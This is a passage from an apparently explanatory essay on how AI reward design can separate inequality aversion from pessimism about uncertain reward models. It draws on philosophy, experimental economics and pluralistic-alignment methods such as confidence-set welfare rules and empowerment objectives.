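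Stefánsson classes this view as egalitarian because how much one person's life contributes depends on how others fare. He also accepts that a reader could instead conclude that preferences behind the veil do not determine what is fair. Small changes in assumptions about what people behind the veil know and how they treat risk have produced four different theories of distribution. The veil is therefore weak evidence for any particular degree of priority.

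Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, questions the assumption of equal chances. If a fifth of the people in a society are poor, an equal chance of being anyone means a 20% chance of being poor. But Rawls was asking how a society's basic institutions should distribute rights, opportunities and income, and the number of poor people depends on which principle the society adopts and on the taxes, wages and jobs that follow. To compare principles, people behind the veil would have to know the size of each class under each one, and Weithman doubts that anyone could.

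Buchak anticipated this objection in a 2023 article. She imagined discovering laws of human behaviour that fixed the size of each class, with 60% of people in the upper class and 20% in each of two others. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, so she saw no reason for the veil of ignorance to hide it. Weithman replies that such laws would depend on a society's culture, technology and balance of power in the labour market. People who chose a principle in light of those facts would be taking them for granted, so they could not use the principle to judge whether those facts were just.

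Weithman's objection concerns principles for a whole society, and he allows that Buchak's method may suit narrower questions, such as how to share scarce medical resources. With only Ann and Bob, there are two positions with one person in each, so the odds are easy to state.

### Two separate attitudes

Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve do not derive either attitude from the other in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* (2018). They begin with a new strain of H1N1 influenza in 2009. The British government could spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antiviral medicine and vaccine for the whole population, or it could take much cheaper measures.

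Their planner wants to improve people's prospects and final well-being, and to reduce inequality in both. The planner is neutral about risks with known odds but cautious when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. Their model represents this caution with a formula from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values those probabilities allow, with more weight on the lowest.

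Suppose the chance that model 1 is right lies somewhere between 20% and 80%. Ann's expected score in option B then lies between 4.2 and 7.8. With a weight of 0.6 on the lower figure, her prospect, like Bob's, is worth 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 7.8 = 5.64, compared with 6 if the odds were known to be even.

In option C, where one person gets 9 and the other 3, the two attitudes reinforce each other. Suppose that with known odds, concern about inequality alone would lead the planner to accept as little as a sure 5.2 for each person instead of C. With unknown odds, each person's prospect in C is worth less, so the planner would accept a little less than 5.2, because giving both people the same sure amount removes the uncertainty as well as the inequality.

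The attitudes conflict in the choice between B and C. Each person's prospect is worth 5.64 in both options. Concern for equality favours B, which involves no inequality but has an uncertain overall distribution. Caution about the overall distribution favours C, where that distribution is certain even though neither person knows their own score.

The better option depends on how strong each attitude is. If the planner values the final distribution in B at 5.64 each, C is better only if the planner values a guaranteed 9-and-3 split at more than that. A planner who judges distributions by maximin would always prefer B, because the worse-off person gets 3 in C under either model but has some chance of 9 in B.

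Treating the attitudes separately also reveals inequality in how much uncertainty each person bears. Suppose Ann and Bob each need a treatment that will leave them at either 9 or 3. Ann's treatment is new and has an unknown chance of success, while Bob's has a known 50% chance. With the same weight of 0.6, Ann's prospect is worth 5.4 and Bob's is worth 6. If both instead had treatments with a chance of success between 25% and 75%, each prospect would be worth 5.7. The total is the same, but Rowe and Voorhoeve's planner prefers the second case because Ann no longer bears all the uncertainty.

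### A case where unknown odds are better

Jabarian (2019), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects that this caution can lead a planner to choose the worse treatment. In his example, a patient takes two doses of a medicine. Each dose is represented by drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back, and the treatment works if the two balls match. The urn for a familiar medicine holds equal numbers of red and black balls, while the urn for a new one holds an unknown mixture.

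Two draws from the familiar urn match half the time. If the share of red balls in the other urn is p, two draws from it match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% when p is 50% and higher otherwise, for example 68% when p is 80%. Taking the new medicine twice is therefore never worse than taking the familiar one twice, and may be much better.

Jabarian's example is an objection to a planner who marks down each unfamiliar dose separately, but not to one who applies Hurwicz's formula to the whole treatment. The chance of a cure is exactly 50% with the familiar medicine and between 50% and 100% with the new one, so even the most cautious version of the formula never ranks the new one lower. Caution has to apply to the patient's possible outcomes, because uncertainty about one step can be harmless or even helpful.

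Jabarian's second objection is harder to answer. He sees no good reason for a planner to impose caution on a patient who is willing to accept unknown odds for a better possible result.

### Bradley's trilemma

In *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity*, Bradley (2022) identifies a more general problem with combining impartiality and caution about unknown odds. Suppose a ball is drawn from an urn. If it is black, Ann gets 9 and Bob gets 3. If it is white, Bob gets 9 and Ann gets 3. The planner can use an urn with equal numbers of black and white balls or one with an unknown mixture. If Ann and Bob both dislike unknown odds, both prefer the first urn. But with either urn, one of them gets 9 and the other gets 3. An impartial planner doesn't mind which person gets which score, and so should be indifferent between the urns.

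An impartial planner can't keep all three of the following:

1. Caution that expected utility theory rules out, such as an aversion to unknown odds.
2. Dominance, including indifference between options whose outcomes are equally good in every state.
3. Respect for unanimous judgements about what is good for each person when equality is not at stake.

Expected utility theorists give up the first. Rowe and Voorhoeve's planner prefers the urn with known odds and so violates dominance in this case. Bradley proves that the trilemma also applies to attitudes to known risks that violate expected utility theory, including Buchak's.

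Bradley also considers whether making inequality aversion exactly as strong as uncertainty aversion would help. If Ann and Bob each consider an uncertain 9 or 3 as good as a sure 5.64, respecting their judgement means valuing C at 5.64 each, while dominance means valuing it at whatever a certain 9-and-3 split is worth. The two agree only if the split is also worth 5.64 each, and he sees no reason why it should be. Even if it were, the problem with the urns would remain, because with known odds Ann and Bob would each value their prospect at 6, and the same split can't be worth both 5.64 and 6.

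### From caution about identity to caution about facts

Harsanyi's argument uses plain averages, so it doesn't support extra caution about which person one will turn out to be or about the facts. Rawls's argument for maximin depends on special conditions, including that the odds are unknown. A designer who knows that two reward models are equally likely to be right doesn't meet that condition, so accepting maximin across people for Rawls's reasons gives that designer no reason to use the worst case across reward models.

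Rowe and Voorhoeve think caution about facts depends on the quality of the evidence. If research showed that the two models were equally likely to be right, the value of B would rise from 5.64 to 6 for each person, and the value of A would stay the same.

Buchak's view comes closest to supporting the same degree of caution about inequality and model uncertainty. Her principle applies whenever we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, so with r(p) = p² it values the uncertain option B at 4.5 for each person, the same as A behind the veil. But Buchak gives everyone an equal chance of being Ann or Bob to treat them equally, whereas the odds on the two models are beliefs that depend on evidence.

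Buchak also allows the degrees of caution to differ once people's attitudes are known. If Ann and Bob are both willing to take risks at even odds, a planner should value B at 6 for each of them. A would still be worth 4.5, because Buchak thinks people can reasonably hold many attitudes to their own risks, but that only one set of weights between people is correct. Bob's willingness to gamble doesn't justify giving him less priority in A, where his score is certain to be 3.

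## Do people's own attitudes to risk and inequality differ?

Experiments and surveys suggest that many people, like Buchak, treat their own risks differently from inequality between people. People who are more cautious about their own risks tend to accept less inequality, but their caution only roughly predicts how much they will accept.

Most of these studies test the idea behind the veil of ignorance. If people dislike an unequal society only because they might end up badly off in it, they should treat it the same way as a private gamble with the same odds. If they consistently treat the two differently, personal risk can't fully explain their dislike of inequality.

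### Gambles and societies

In *Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?*, Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman (2005) had people choose between lotteries and between imagined societies. The median relative risk aversion was between 2 and 3. At that level, an even chance of 9 or 3 is worth the same as a certain amount between about 4.0 and 4.5. Economists often use relative risk aversion to measure aversion to social inequality too. But most participants were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society, which aversion to their own risks would not explain.

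Figures based on income don't carry over directly to well-being scores. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, point out that even a utilitarian will want to redistribute income if extra money does more good for the poor than for the rich.

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, used life satisfaction instead. They showed 300 people in the UK descriptions of five lives, from one with a much-loved job and close friends to one with serious illness and constant loneliness. The participants' median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10.

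In the personal task, participants chose between a guaranteed life and a medical gamble that could lead to a better or a worse one. In the social task, they chose between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell until the participant accepted the gamble or the unequal policy.

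If the highest chance of loss someone will accept is p, they weigh the loss (1 − p)/p times as much as the gain. The typical participant refused personal gambles with a 1 in 2 chance of loss but accepted them at 1 in 5. Cooper and colleagues placed that person's limit between the two, at about 0.32, which means the loss counted about 2.2 times as much as the gain. For policies, the typical participant accepted only when the chance of loss fell to 1 in 10, and the loss counted about 6.1 times as much as the gain.

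When gambles involving death were excluded, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society. The correlation between the two attitudes was 0.62, though inconsistent answers may have lowered it. If a fifth of the variance in each measure were noise, the underlying correlation would be 0.62/0.8, or about 0.78.

Cooper and colleagues also report that 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to risk. However, in their results table, 73% is the share whose inequality aversion was at least as great as their risk aversion, so it seems to include ties. That share would be 100% if everyone were equally averse to both. The difference between the typical ratios is better evidence that the two attitudes differ.

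It is less clear that dislike of inequality caused the gap. The personal task was medical and always came first, while the social task put participants in the role of a policymaker. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious when choosing for others because they don't know others' preferences. This is Buchak's reason for caution, and it would apply even if everyone were certain to get the same outcome.

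### One gambler or two people

Laboratory experiments with money have found smaller gaps. Schokkaert and Tarroux review three, by Schildberg-Hörisch, by Frignani and Ponti, and by Heufer and colleagues. Participants could raise the lower of two payments by reducing the higher one, which usually lowered the total. In one version, the payments were two equally likely outcomes of a private gamble. In the other, they went to two people, and the participant had an equal chance of being either.

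| Experiment | Participants | Measure | Private gamble | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schildberg-Hörisch | 167 | Points given up by the good position, out of 12 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Frignani and Ponti | 192 | Penalty per unit of standard deviation | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| Heufer and colleagues | 92 | Median γ | 1.04 | 1.16 |

With Frignani and Ponti's penalties, a private gamble between 9 and 3 is worth 5.05, and payments of 9 to one person and 3 to another are worth 4.96. The difference is not statistically significant. Each participant did only one version, so the experiment can't show whether the same person would treat the two alike.

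Heufer and colleagues gave every participant 40 choices about risk and 40 about inequality. For 51 of the 92 participants, they couldn't rule out that the person treated both kinds of choice alike. Another 24 gave more to the poorer person than to their own bad outcome, and 17 gave less. The averages for the two kinds of choice were close partly because these differences cancelled out.

Two other studies give conflicting evidence on whether people's attitudes to risk and inequality differ. In one, an experiment by Kameda and colleagues described in *Economics of the community mechanism*, participants divided payoffs among three other people and chose lotteries for themselves. Those who favoured the worst-off recipient often also chose the lottery with the highest minimum payoff. Kameda and colleagues suspect that people make both decisions by imagining themselves in another position.

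In *Siblings, not triplets*, Atkinson, Dietz and colleagues (2009) surveyed more than 3,000 people about risk, income inequality between places and income inequality over time, and found that the three attitudes were only weakly correlated. Their subject was climate economics, where a single coefficient often represents all three. (This is not the Atkinson who devised the inequality index.)

### Planners with nothing at stake

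A participant behind a veil of ignorance still has a personal stake. Other experiments remove it by having participants decide only for other people.

Schokkaert and Tarroux describe one at Erasmus University Rotterdam, in which 55 participants chose how to distribute risks among ten others. In one set of choices, each of the ten would get either 10 or 5 euros. Four of the possible arrangements resemble the options for Ann and Bob:

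- Student identity numbers decide which five people get 10 euros (like option A).
- One draw decides whether all ten get 10 euros or all get 5 (like B).
- A random draw picks the five people who get 10 euros (like C).
- Everyone gets 7.50 euros (like D, but without the lower average).

Participants also considered giving each person a separate lottery. They liked this about as much as the sure 7.50 and at least as much as the shared draw. They liked choosing five people at random less than these options, and choosing by identity number least.

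So participants ranked B above C and C above A. None of the three rules for combining priority with uncertainty gives this order, because each ranks at least two of these options equally.

Ranking C above A shows a preference for giving people equal chances, because both arrangements leave five people with 10 euros and five with 5. Ranking B above C could reflect either a dislike of unequal outcomes or a liking for collective risk, because B avoids unequal outcomes but makes the group's total uncertain. A statistical model of all the choices supported the second explanation. By that estimate, participants disliked unequal chances and individual risk but liked unequal outcomes and collective risk.

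Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2023), in *An experimental investigation of social risk preferences for health*, gave 146 students and recent graduates similar choices about two groups' remaining years of life. The table compares the two experiments:

| Choice | Rotterdam experiment, money | Attema and colleagues, life years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances (C) or a known loser (A) | C preferred | 84% mostly chose C |
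| Shared fate (B) or opposite fates (C) | B preferred | 52% mostly chose C, no clear majority |

About 62% of Attema and colleagues' participants were mostly risk-averse when choosing on the groups' behalf. This had no significant relation to whether they disliked unequal chances. But 84% of participants shared the same attitude to unequal chances, which left little variation to relate to risk aversion, so this is weak evidence that the two attitudes are independent.

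In the choice between B and C, risk-averse participants more often chose opposite fates, which guarantee an unequal outcome but fix the total number of life years. They were thus more likely to accept inequality, the opposite of what a single coefficient for both attitudes would imply. This link was clear among the health policy students but not among the business students.

Both experiments measure how people handle other people's risks, so neither shows how cautious the same participants would be about their own.

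An experiment by Cettolin and Riedl, also in Schokkaert and Tarroux's review, comes closer to the case where only Bob's score is uncertain. Ninety participants in Maastricht divided 16 euros between one recipient whose payment was certain and another whose payment could be risky. When neither recipient faced any risk, participants gave the second 8.39 euros on average. When the second had a 20% chance of receiving five times the amount allocated and otherwise got nothing, the average allocation fell to 5.10 euros. The participants disagreed widely. The choices of 43% best fitted a rule of equalizing expected payments, while 36% acted like utilitarians who assume extra money is worth less to someone who already has more.

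### When a partner shares the risk

In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) varied a partner's payment while keeping the participant's own risk the same. In one task, the partner always received the same amount as the participant. In another, the partner received more when the participant received less, and vice versa, so taking any risk made their payments unequal. Participants chose the safe option over 50% more often in the second task, which aversion to personal risk can't explain because their own odds were the same in both.

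In another task, participants set the chances of two outcomes, one better for them and the other better for their partner. Between 50% and 60% consistently gave up some of their own chance of winning to make the odds fairer. These people were not more tolerant of risk in general, although an earlier model of fairness predicts they should be.

A similar experiment in Uganda gave a different result. Clist, D'Exelle and Verschoor (2024), in *Risk Taking With Social Consequences*, had 320 villagers choose among eight lotteries, from a sure 7,000 shillings to an even chance of 22,000 or nothing. The chosen lottery also applied to an anonymous partner. In one case the two would win or lose together, and in another they were certain to have opposite luck. When their luck was opposite, 41% of the villagers took more risk than when it was shared, 33% took less and 26% took the same.

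Clist and colleagues call the first group inequality-seeking, but random choices would have put about 44% of people in it, about 44% in the group that took less risk, and about 12% in the group that showed no change. The results as a whole were not random, but the size of the inequality-seeking group does not by itself show that people like inequality. Only a slim majority stayed in the same group when they chose again with a different partner.

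Some cautious participants may also have chosen more risk when their partner had opposite luck because they expected the winner to share. Clist and colleagues note that strong norms of sharing could have this effect. With opposite luck, the riskiest lottery guarantees the pair a total of 22,000 shillings, whereas with shared luck they get 44,000 or nothing. Reversing the partner's luck also fixed the pair's total in Feldman and López Vargas's experiment, so the increase in safe choices there is the net effect of concern about inequality and any concern about the total.

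The Ugandan experiment also helps to explain the British survey. Participants chose a lottery about half a step safer when their partner would share the outcome than when they chose only for themselves. Inequality was impossible in either case, so people can be more cautious when others are involved without being averse to inequality. However, participants always chose for themselves first, so the order may have affected the result.

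### What people do when the odds are unknown

In most of these experiments on risk, participants know the odds. A designer who is pessimistic about a reward model often doesn't know how likely the model is to be wrong, so the closest human attitude to that pessimism is aversion to ambiguity, or unknown odds.

In *Econographics* (2023), Chapman, Dean and colleagues measured this attitude alongside inequality aversion. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans tasks that measured 21 kinds of behaviour, mostly with real money at stake. They repeated many of the measures to correct for inconsistent answers, then looked for groups of behaviours that went together.

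Ambiguity aversion and inequality aversion fell into separate groups. People who were more averse to ambiguity also tended to dislike compound lotteries, in which one lottery determines the odds of another. Stefánsson's coin, which has either two heads or two tails, is a simple example. Inequality aversion, defined here as a dislike of having either more or less than another person, was correlated with one kind of risk aversion.

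The attitude to risk people showed in how much they would pay for a lottery ticket was largely independent of the one they showed in how much they would accept to sell one. A designer who wanted to set inequality aversion from people's attitudes to risk would therefore first have to decide which of the two to use.

Chapman and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence against using a person's inequality aversion to set pessimism about a reward model. But their participants bet their own money and compared their own payments with someone else's, rather than judging how to treat Ann and Bob when two models disagree about what is good for them.

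### Could one coefficient serve for both?

Cooper and colleagues' results show how much the choice of coefficient could matter. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45 out of 10. Averaging participants' utility curves from personal gambles gave an equally distributed equivalent of 6.99, while the curves from policy choices gave 6.53. A planner who took the coefficient from personal gambles would therefore give up to 0.46 points of average life satisfaction for equality, half the 0.92 points that people's policy choices imply.

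Both figures depend on how people treat small chances. Someone who gives too much weight to a 1-in-1,000 risk will look more averse to loss than they are. Cooper and colleagues' estimates of the amount worth giving up, including some based on the median participant, ranged from 0.46 to 1.76 points. A typical correction for this overweighting lowered the range to between 0.30 and 0.74. The correction is uncertain because nobody had measured how people weigh chances below 1 in 100.

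The wording of a question can matter even more. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a Finnish survey by Pirttilä and Uusitalo that measured aversion to income inequality in two ways. Respondents said whether they would support a tax on high earners if only part of the money reached the poor, and they chose between two wage distributions. The median γ was below 0.5 by the first method and above 3 by the second. For incomes of 9 and 3, the equally distributed equivalent would be above 5.6 by the first method and below about 4.0 by the second.

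A single coefficient is not a reliable measure of both risk aversion and inequality aversion. The laboratory averages are close enough that, when the odds are known, one value might describe a group's overall choices about private gambles and about payments to two people. But it would misdescribe many individuals in the group, and it would be little help in deciding how cautious to be when the odds are unknown.

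## How can the two attitudes be told apart and set separately?

A designer can set the two attitudes separately by using two coefficients. One sets the penalty for a response whose scores vary across reward models, and the other sets the penalty for variation across people. Outsiders can then look for signs of each attitude in how the system values options A, B, C and D.

### A rule with two parameters

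Let γ_M be the strength of pessimism about the reward models and γ_P the strength of inequality aversion. The rule uses Atkinson's power form twice:

1. For each person, combine the models into a certainty equivalent: e_i = (Σ_m p_m x_im^(1−γ_M))^(1/(1−γ_M)).
2. Combine the people into an equally distributed equivalent: V = (mean_i e_i^(1−γ_P))^(1/(1−γ_P)).

Setting either γ to 0 makes its step a plain average, and setting it to 1 makes it a geometric mean. If γ_M equals γ_P, the two steps reduce to the pooled rule. The designer can also reverse the order, finding the equally distributed equivalent under each model first and then the certainty equivalent of the results.

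With γ_P at 2 and γ_M at 1, A is worth 4.5 and B about 5.20 in either order. Only C's value depends on the order. If the designer combines the models first, Ann and Bob both have a certainty equivalent of about 5.20, so there is no inequality to penalise and C gets B's value. If the designer combines the people first, C is worth 4.5 under each model, so there is no uncertainty to penalise and C gets A's value.

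Each order therefore misses a distinction, and Gajdos and Maurin (2004), in *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities*, reject both for this reason. Their main condition, applied to uncertain incomes, is a form of dominance, which says that one option is better overall if it is at least as good in every state and for every person, and strictly better in some state or for some person. Together with four more technical conditions, this implies that whenever the two orders give different values, the right value lies strictly between them. *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* had already proposed one such compromise, a weighted average of the two orders that uses the Gini index to measure inequality.

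If each order gets half the weight, C is worth about 4.85, which places it between A and B. Participants in the Rotterdam experiment ranked the three options the same way. But like other mixed rules, this compromise can rank C above an option that is better under both models, such as a sure 4.7 for each person. Gajdos and Maurin's condition permits this because C gives each person a prospect worth 5.20, which is better than the sure 4.7.

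### Each rule has its own pattern

The rules valued so far either express inequality aversion alone or use one function for both attitudes. Two more rules are pessimistic but not inequality-averse. The first, pessimism about the average, takes the mean of Ann's and Bob's scores under each model, then applies φ(u) = −1/u across the models. The second, pessimism about each person, applies φ across the models for Ann and Bob separately, then takes the mean of the two results.

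| Rule | A (unequal, certain) | B (equal, uncertain) | C (unequal, uncertain) | D (equal, certain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Ex ante priority | 4.5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Pessimism about the average | 6 | 4.5 | 6 | 5 |
| Pessimism about each person | 6 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Pooled rule, including ex post priority | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

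No two rows are the same. Rules that are only inequality-averse give A a lower value than B, and rules that are only pessimistic give A a higher value than B. The value of C then shows whether the rule combines the models or the people first.

An outsider who sees only the system's choices can offer it A, B and C against D, one at a time. For example, a system using Fleurbaey's rule would choose B over D but reject A and C. The test works only if the aversion is strong enough. With γ at 1, a spread of 9 and 3 is worth 5.20, so the system would still choose it over D. The outsider should therefore raise the sure amount in D until the system switches to D. The amount at which it switches is the value of the other option, and the outsider can use that value to work out γ.

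*Comparing aversions to outcome inequality and social risk in health and income* (Abásolo and Tsuchiya, 2019) used this method with people in and around Madrid and Barcelona. Respondents considered a community of 1,000 people and chose between a certain loss of two weeks of health for everyone and an alternative with a larger loss. In one version of the alternative, exactly 500 randomly chosen people would bear the larger loss (like C). In the other, there was an even chance that everyone would bear it or nobody would (like B). The larger loss rose from three weeks to as many as six, until the respondent preferred the certain two weeks for all. Separate questions covered lost income.

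Respondents were more averse to the shared risk than to the unequal outcome when health was at stake, but more averse to the unequal outcome when income was at stake. In an earlier analysis of the same four questions, *Inequality and Risk Aversion in Health and Income* (2013), Abásolo and Tsuchiya could not rule out that the two attitudes were equally strong for income. They always asked about inequality before risk, which may have affected the answers.

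### Four tests

Instead of comparing separate options, a tester can change one thing about an option and see how its value responds.

- Swap Ann's and Bob's scores under model 2 only. This turns A into C. Each model still gives one person 9 and the other 3, but Bob now has the same prospects as Ann.
- Swap the two models' scores for Bob only. This turns B into C. Each person still has an even chance of 9 or 3, but their fortunes are now opposed.
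- Reveal which model is right. Pessimism about the models then has nothing to act on, while any objection to A remains.
- Remove Bob, so that the system chooses only for Ann. Inequality aversion then has nothing to act on.

| Rule | A becomes C | B becomes C | C once the right model is known | Ann alone, with 9 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante priority | 4.5 → 6 | 6 → 6 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Fleurbaey's rule | 4.5 → 4.5 | 6 → 4.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
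| Pessimism about the average | 6 → 6 | 4.5 → 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Pessimism about each person | 6 → 4.5 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Pooled rule | 4.5 → 4.5 | 4.5 → 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Inequality aversion is stronger than pessimism if the value rises when C replaces A, or falls when C replaces B. Pessimism is stronger if the value moves in the opposite direction. Each swap works for only one order of calculation, so a tester who doesn't know the order needs both.

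Each of the other two tests measures one attitude. With γ_P at 2 and γ_M at 1, C is worth 4.5 once the right model is known, which reflects inequality aversion alone. Ann's gamble is worth 5.20, which reflects pessimism alone.

Revealing the model also exposes a fault in pessimism about each person. Under this rule, C is worth 4.5 before the model is revealed and 6 afterwards, whichever model is right. The rule therefore ranks D above C, although C has a higher average than D under both models. Ex ante priority violates dominance in the opposite way.

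### Where the tests fail

Usually nobody can reveal which reward model is right, so a tester can only set one model's probability to 1 in the formula. This tests the formula, not the trained policy. The developer would have to retrain the policy with the new probabilities to see how it changes. The policy's behaviour also depends on its starting point, the KL penalty and how long it trained.

Neither swap test works on pooled rules, because swapping doesn't change the set of four numbers that the rule combines. The other two tests still work, and they show inequality aversion and pessimism of equal strength. But they can't establish which of the two the designer wanted.

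A rule that takes the minimum across both people and models behaves in the same way. A, B and C are all worth 3 before and after the swaps, and so is Ann's gamble. Adjusting D doesn't reveal a milder version of either attitude, because any sure amount above 3 beats all three options. The tests do work on a rule with only one minimum. For example, if the system takes the lower score across people and then averages over the models, A is worth 3 and B is worth 6.

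If the developer hasn't recorded who made each judgement, the tester can't tell Ann's scores from Bob's, and so can't swap their rows or remove one person. Groups inferred from the data, as in *MaxMin-RLHF*, are only a partial substitute for these records.

Errors that all the models share are harder to detect because the tests seem to work. Suppose both models score Bob 3 in option A, but the response is worth 7 to him. Giving either model a probability of 1 leaves his score at 3, so A seems certain to leave a gap of six points when the true gap is two. Rearranging the models' scores won't reveal the mistake, so the tester needs evidence from outside the ensemble, such as Bob's own rating of what he received.

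### A confidence set for each party

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, keep the statistical problem apart from the question of how to weigh people. Their method trains one policy for several parties, each of which may be a person or a group. It works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons between responses, each labelled with the party that made it.
2. Estimate every party's reward function jointly. The method assumes that all the parties care about the same few features of a response but weigh them differently.
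3. Draw a confidence set around each party's estimate, containing the reward functions that remain plausible given that party's data.
4. Give each policy the lowest welfare it could have if every party's true reward function lay in its confidence set, then choose the policy with the highest result.

Welfare can be the average of the parties' expected rewards (utilitarian), their geometric mean (Nash) or the lowest of them (egalitarian). The designer can switch between these without changing the first three steps.

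Each party has its own confidence set, and welfare rises whenever any party's reward rises. The least favourable combination is therefore the one that gives every party its own worst plausible reward. This makes the method pessimistic about each person before it combines people. If each confidence set contained just the two candidate scores for Ann or Bob, the results would be:

| Option | Utilitarian | Nash | Egalitarian |
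|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5.20 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the first two kinds of welfare, A and B have different values, so the swap that turns A into C still reveals the pessimism. The egalitarian version takes the lowest reward in each set and then the lowest of those across parties, which is the same as taking the single lowest reward across all the sets.

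The designer can partly separate the two attitudes by adjusting the size of the confidence sets. Suppose Ann's estimated reward is 6 with a lowest plausible value of 5.5, and Bob's is 6.5 with a lowest plausible value of 4.5 because he has supplied a smaller amount of relevant data. Ann has the lower estimate, but the egalitarian method works to raise Bob's score because his lowest plausible value is lower. If the developer publishes both numbers for each party, outsiders can see that Bob's priority comes from a lack of data.

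Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's true welfare falls short of the best possible by no more than a constant times

C\* × √((r² + d·r²·log(d)/M + log(M/δ))/n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M is the number of parties, d is the number of features and r is the number of feature combinations the parties share. C\* is large if some party's data contain little information about the responses the best policy would give. Quadrupling the comparisons per party halves the other factor, and adding parties helps everyone because each party's data contribute to learning the common features. The same bound holds for all three kinds of welfare, so protecting the worst-off party doesn't weaken the guarantee. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than a bound proportional to C\* × √(r/n), which leaves a gap between their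 own bound and what might be possible.

Zhong and colleagues tested the Nash version in a simulation with 24 parties divided into three clusters with different preferences. It came closer to the best possible Nash welfare than three alternatives at every reported sample size. Estimating each party separately improved with more data. Fitting one reward model to everyone's comparisons did not close the gap, even when each party had equal weight, because a single model couldn't represent the three clusters. The alternatives used estimates without a pessimistic correction, so the simulation doesn't show how much of the advantage came from pessimism and how much from the joint estimation. They did not train a language model.

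The method also requires a zero point for the rewards, which comparisons don't determine. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that different zero points can lead to different best policies and that their guarantees hold only for the one they choose.

Giving each party its own score can also give people a reason to answer dishonestly, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic welfare rules like theirs don't rule this out. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes an algorithm, the "Pessimistic Median of MLEs", under which honest answers are approximately the best strategy for everyone. It also starts with a confidence set for each person, but it combines people with a median. Its error bound separates the error from using a median instead of an average, which shrinks as more people take part, from the error due to pessimism, which shrinks as each person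 supplies more comparisons. But a median may not reflect how badly a minority fares, so this protection against dishonesty leaves little room for inequality aversion.

### Separate parameters for people, time and uncertainty

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an objective with a separate parameter for each attitude. The AI system would try to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide range of goals, instead of a reward learned from their preferences. Heitzig and Potham measure power in bits. Someone who is certain to reach whichever of four goals they choose has 2 bits, and someone with only one possible outcome has 0.

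The objective combines people first, then moments in time, then the possible courses of events. For a single moment it reduces to

−log₂ E[(Σ_i 2^(−ξ·I_i))^(η·ρ)]

where I_i is person i's power. The parameter ξ sets aversion to inequality between people, η sets aversion to inequality over time, and ρ sets aversion to uncertainty. The formula has the same exponential form as the Kolm–Pollak equivalent and the entropic reward.

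Suppose ξ is 1, and replace the scores of 9 and 3 with 2 bits and 0 bits. In A, where Ann always has 2 bits and Bob has none, the sum inside the brackets is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. In B it is 0.5 if both have 2 bits and 2 if both have none. The system prefers the option for which the average of this sum, raised to the power ηρ, is lower:

| ηρ | A | B | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.06 | B |
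| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | Neither |
| 2 | 1.56 | 2.13 | A |

The designer can make the system give more weight to inequality or more weight to uncertainty. C always gets the same value as A because the objective combines values across people first.

The attitudes merge, however, if η and ρ are both 1. The objective then depends on a single weighted sum over every person, moment and course of events, which is a pooled rule. Heitzig and Potham point out that the system can calculate the objective recursively, one step at a time, only if ρ = 1. A designer who wants recursive calculation can therefore separate aversion to uncertainty from aversion to inequality only by changing η, which also changes the attitude to inequality over time. Their first version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), had the same limitation because it took a plain expectation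 over uncertain events and had no ρ, so η had to govern both time and uncertainty.

Uncertainty also enters through a fourth parameter, ζ, which makes people count as more powerful if they can reach their goals reliably. With ζ at 2, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while one who can choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible outcomes in total, has 0 bits. Lowering ρ would not remove this part of the system's caution, and the test with one person would detect it.

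The inequality aversion can be very strong. If ξ is 2 and four people have 1 bit each, no gain to three of them can make up for reducing the fourth to 0. Heitzig and Potham chose this deliberately because they worry mainly that AI could leave people without power.

None of these parameters expresses pessimism about the system's own world model. The parameter ρ covers chance events that the model predicts, not errors in its predictions. To guard against model error, Heitzig and Potham use a policy that takes the highest-scoring action more often than any other, but not always. This limits how far the system exploits any mistake, but it doesn't steer the system away from actions with doubtful scores, as a pessimistic score would. A designer could add such pessimism by averaging over several candidate world models with another concave function. So far the evidence consists of proofs and analyses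 of simple situations, and Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger ones.

### Uncertain treatments

Health economists separated the two attitudes earlier. Echazu and Nocetti (2013), in *Priority Setting in Health Care*, devised a welfare function for sharing medical resources when the severity of an illness or the effect of a treatment is uncertain. It replaces each patient's uncertain health with a certainty equivalent, then combines these values across patients with an inequality-averse function. This is the two-parameter rule, combining over uncertainty first and people second. They found that uncertainty can change the best allocation very differently than it does under standard expected utility.

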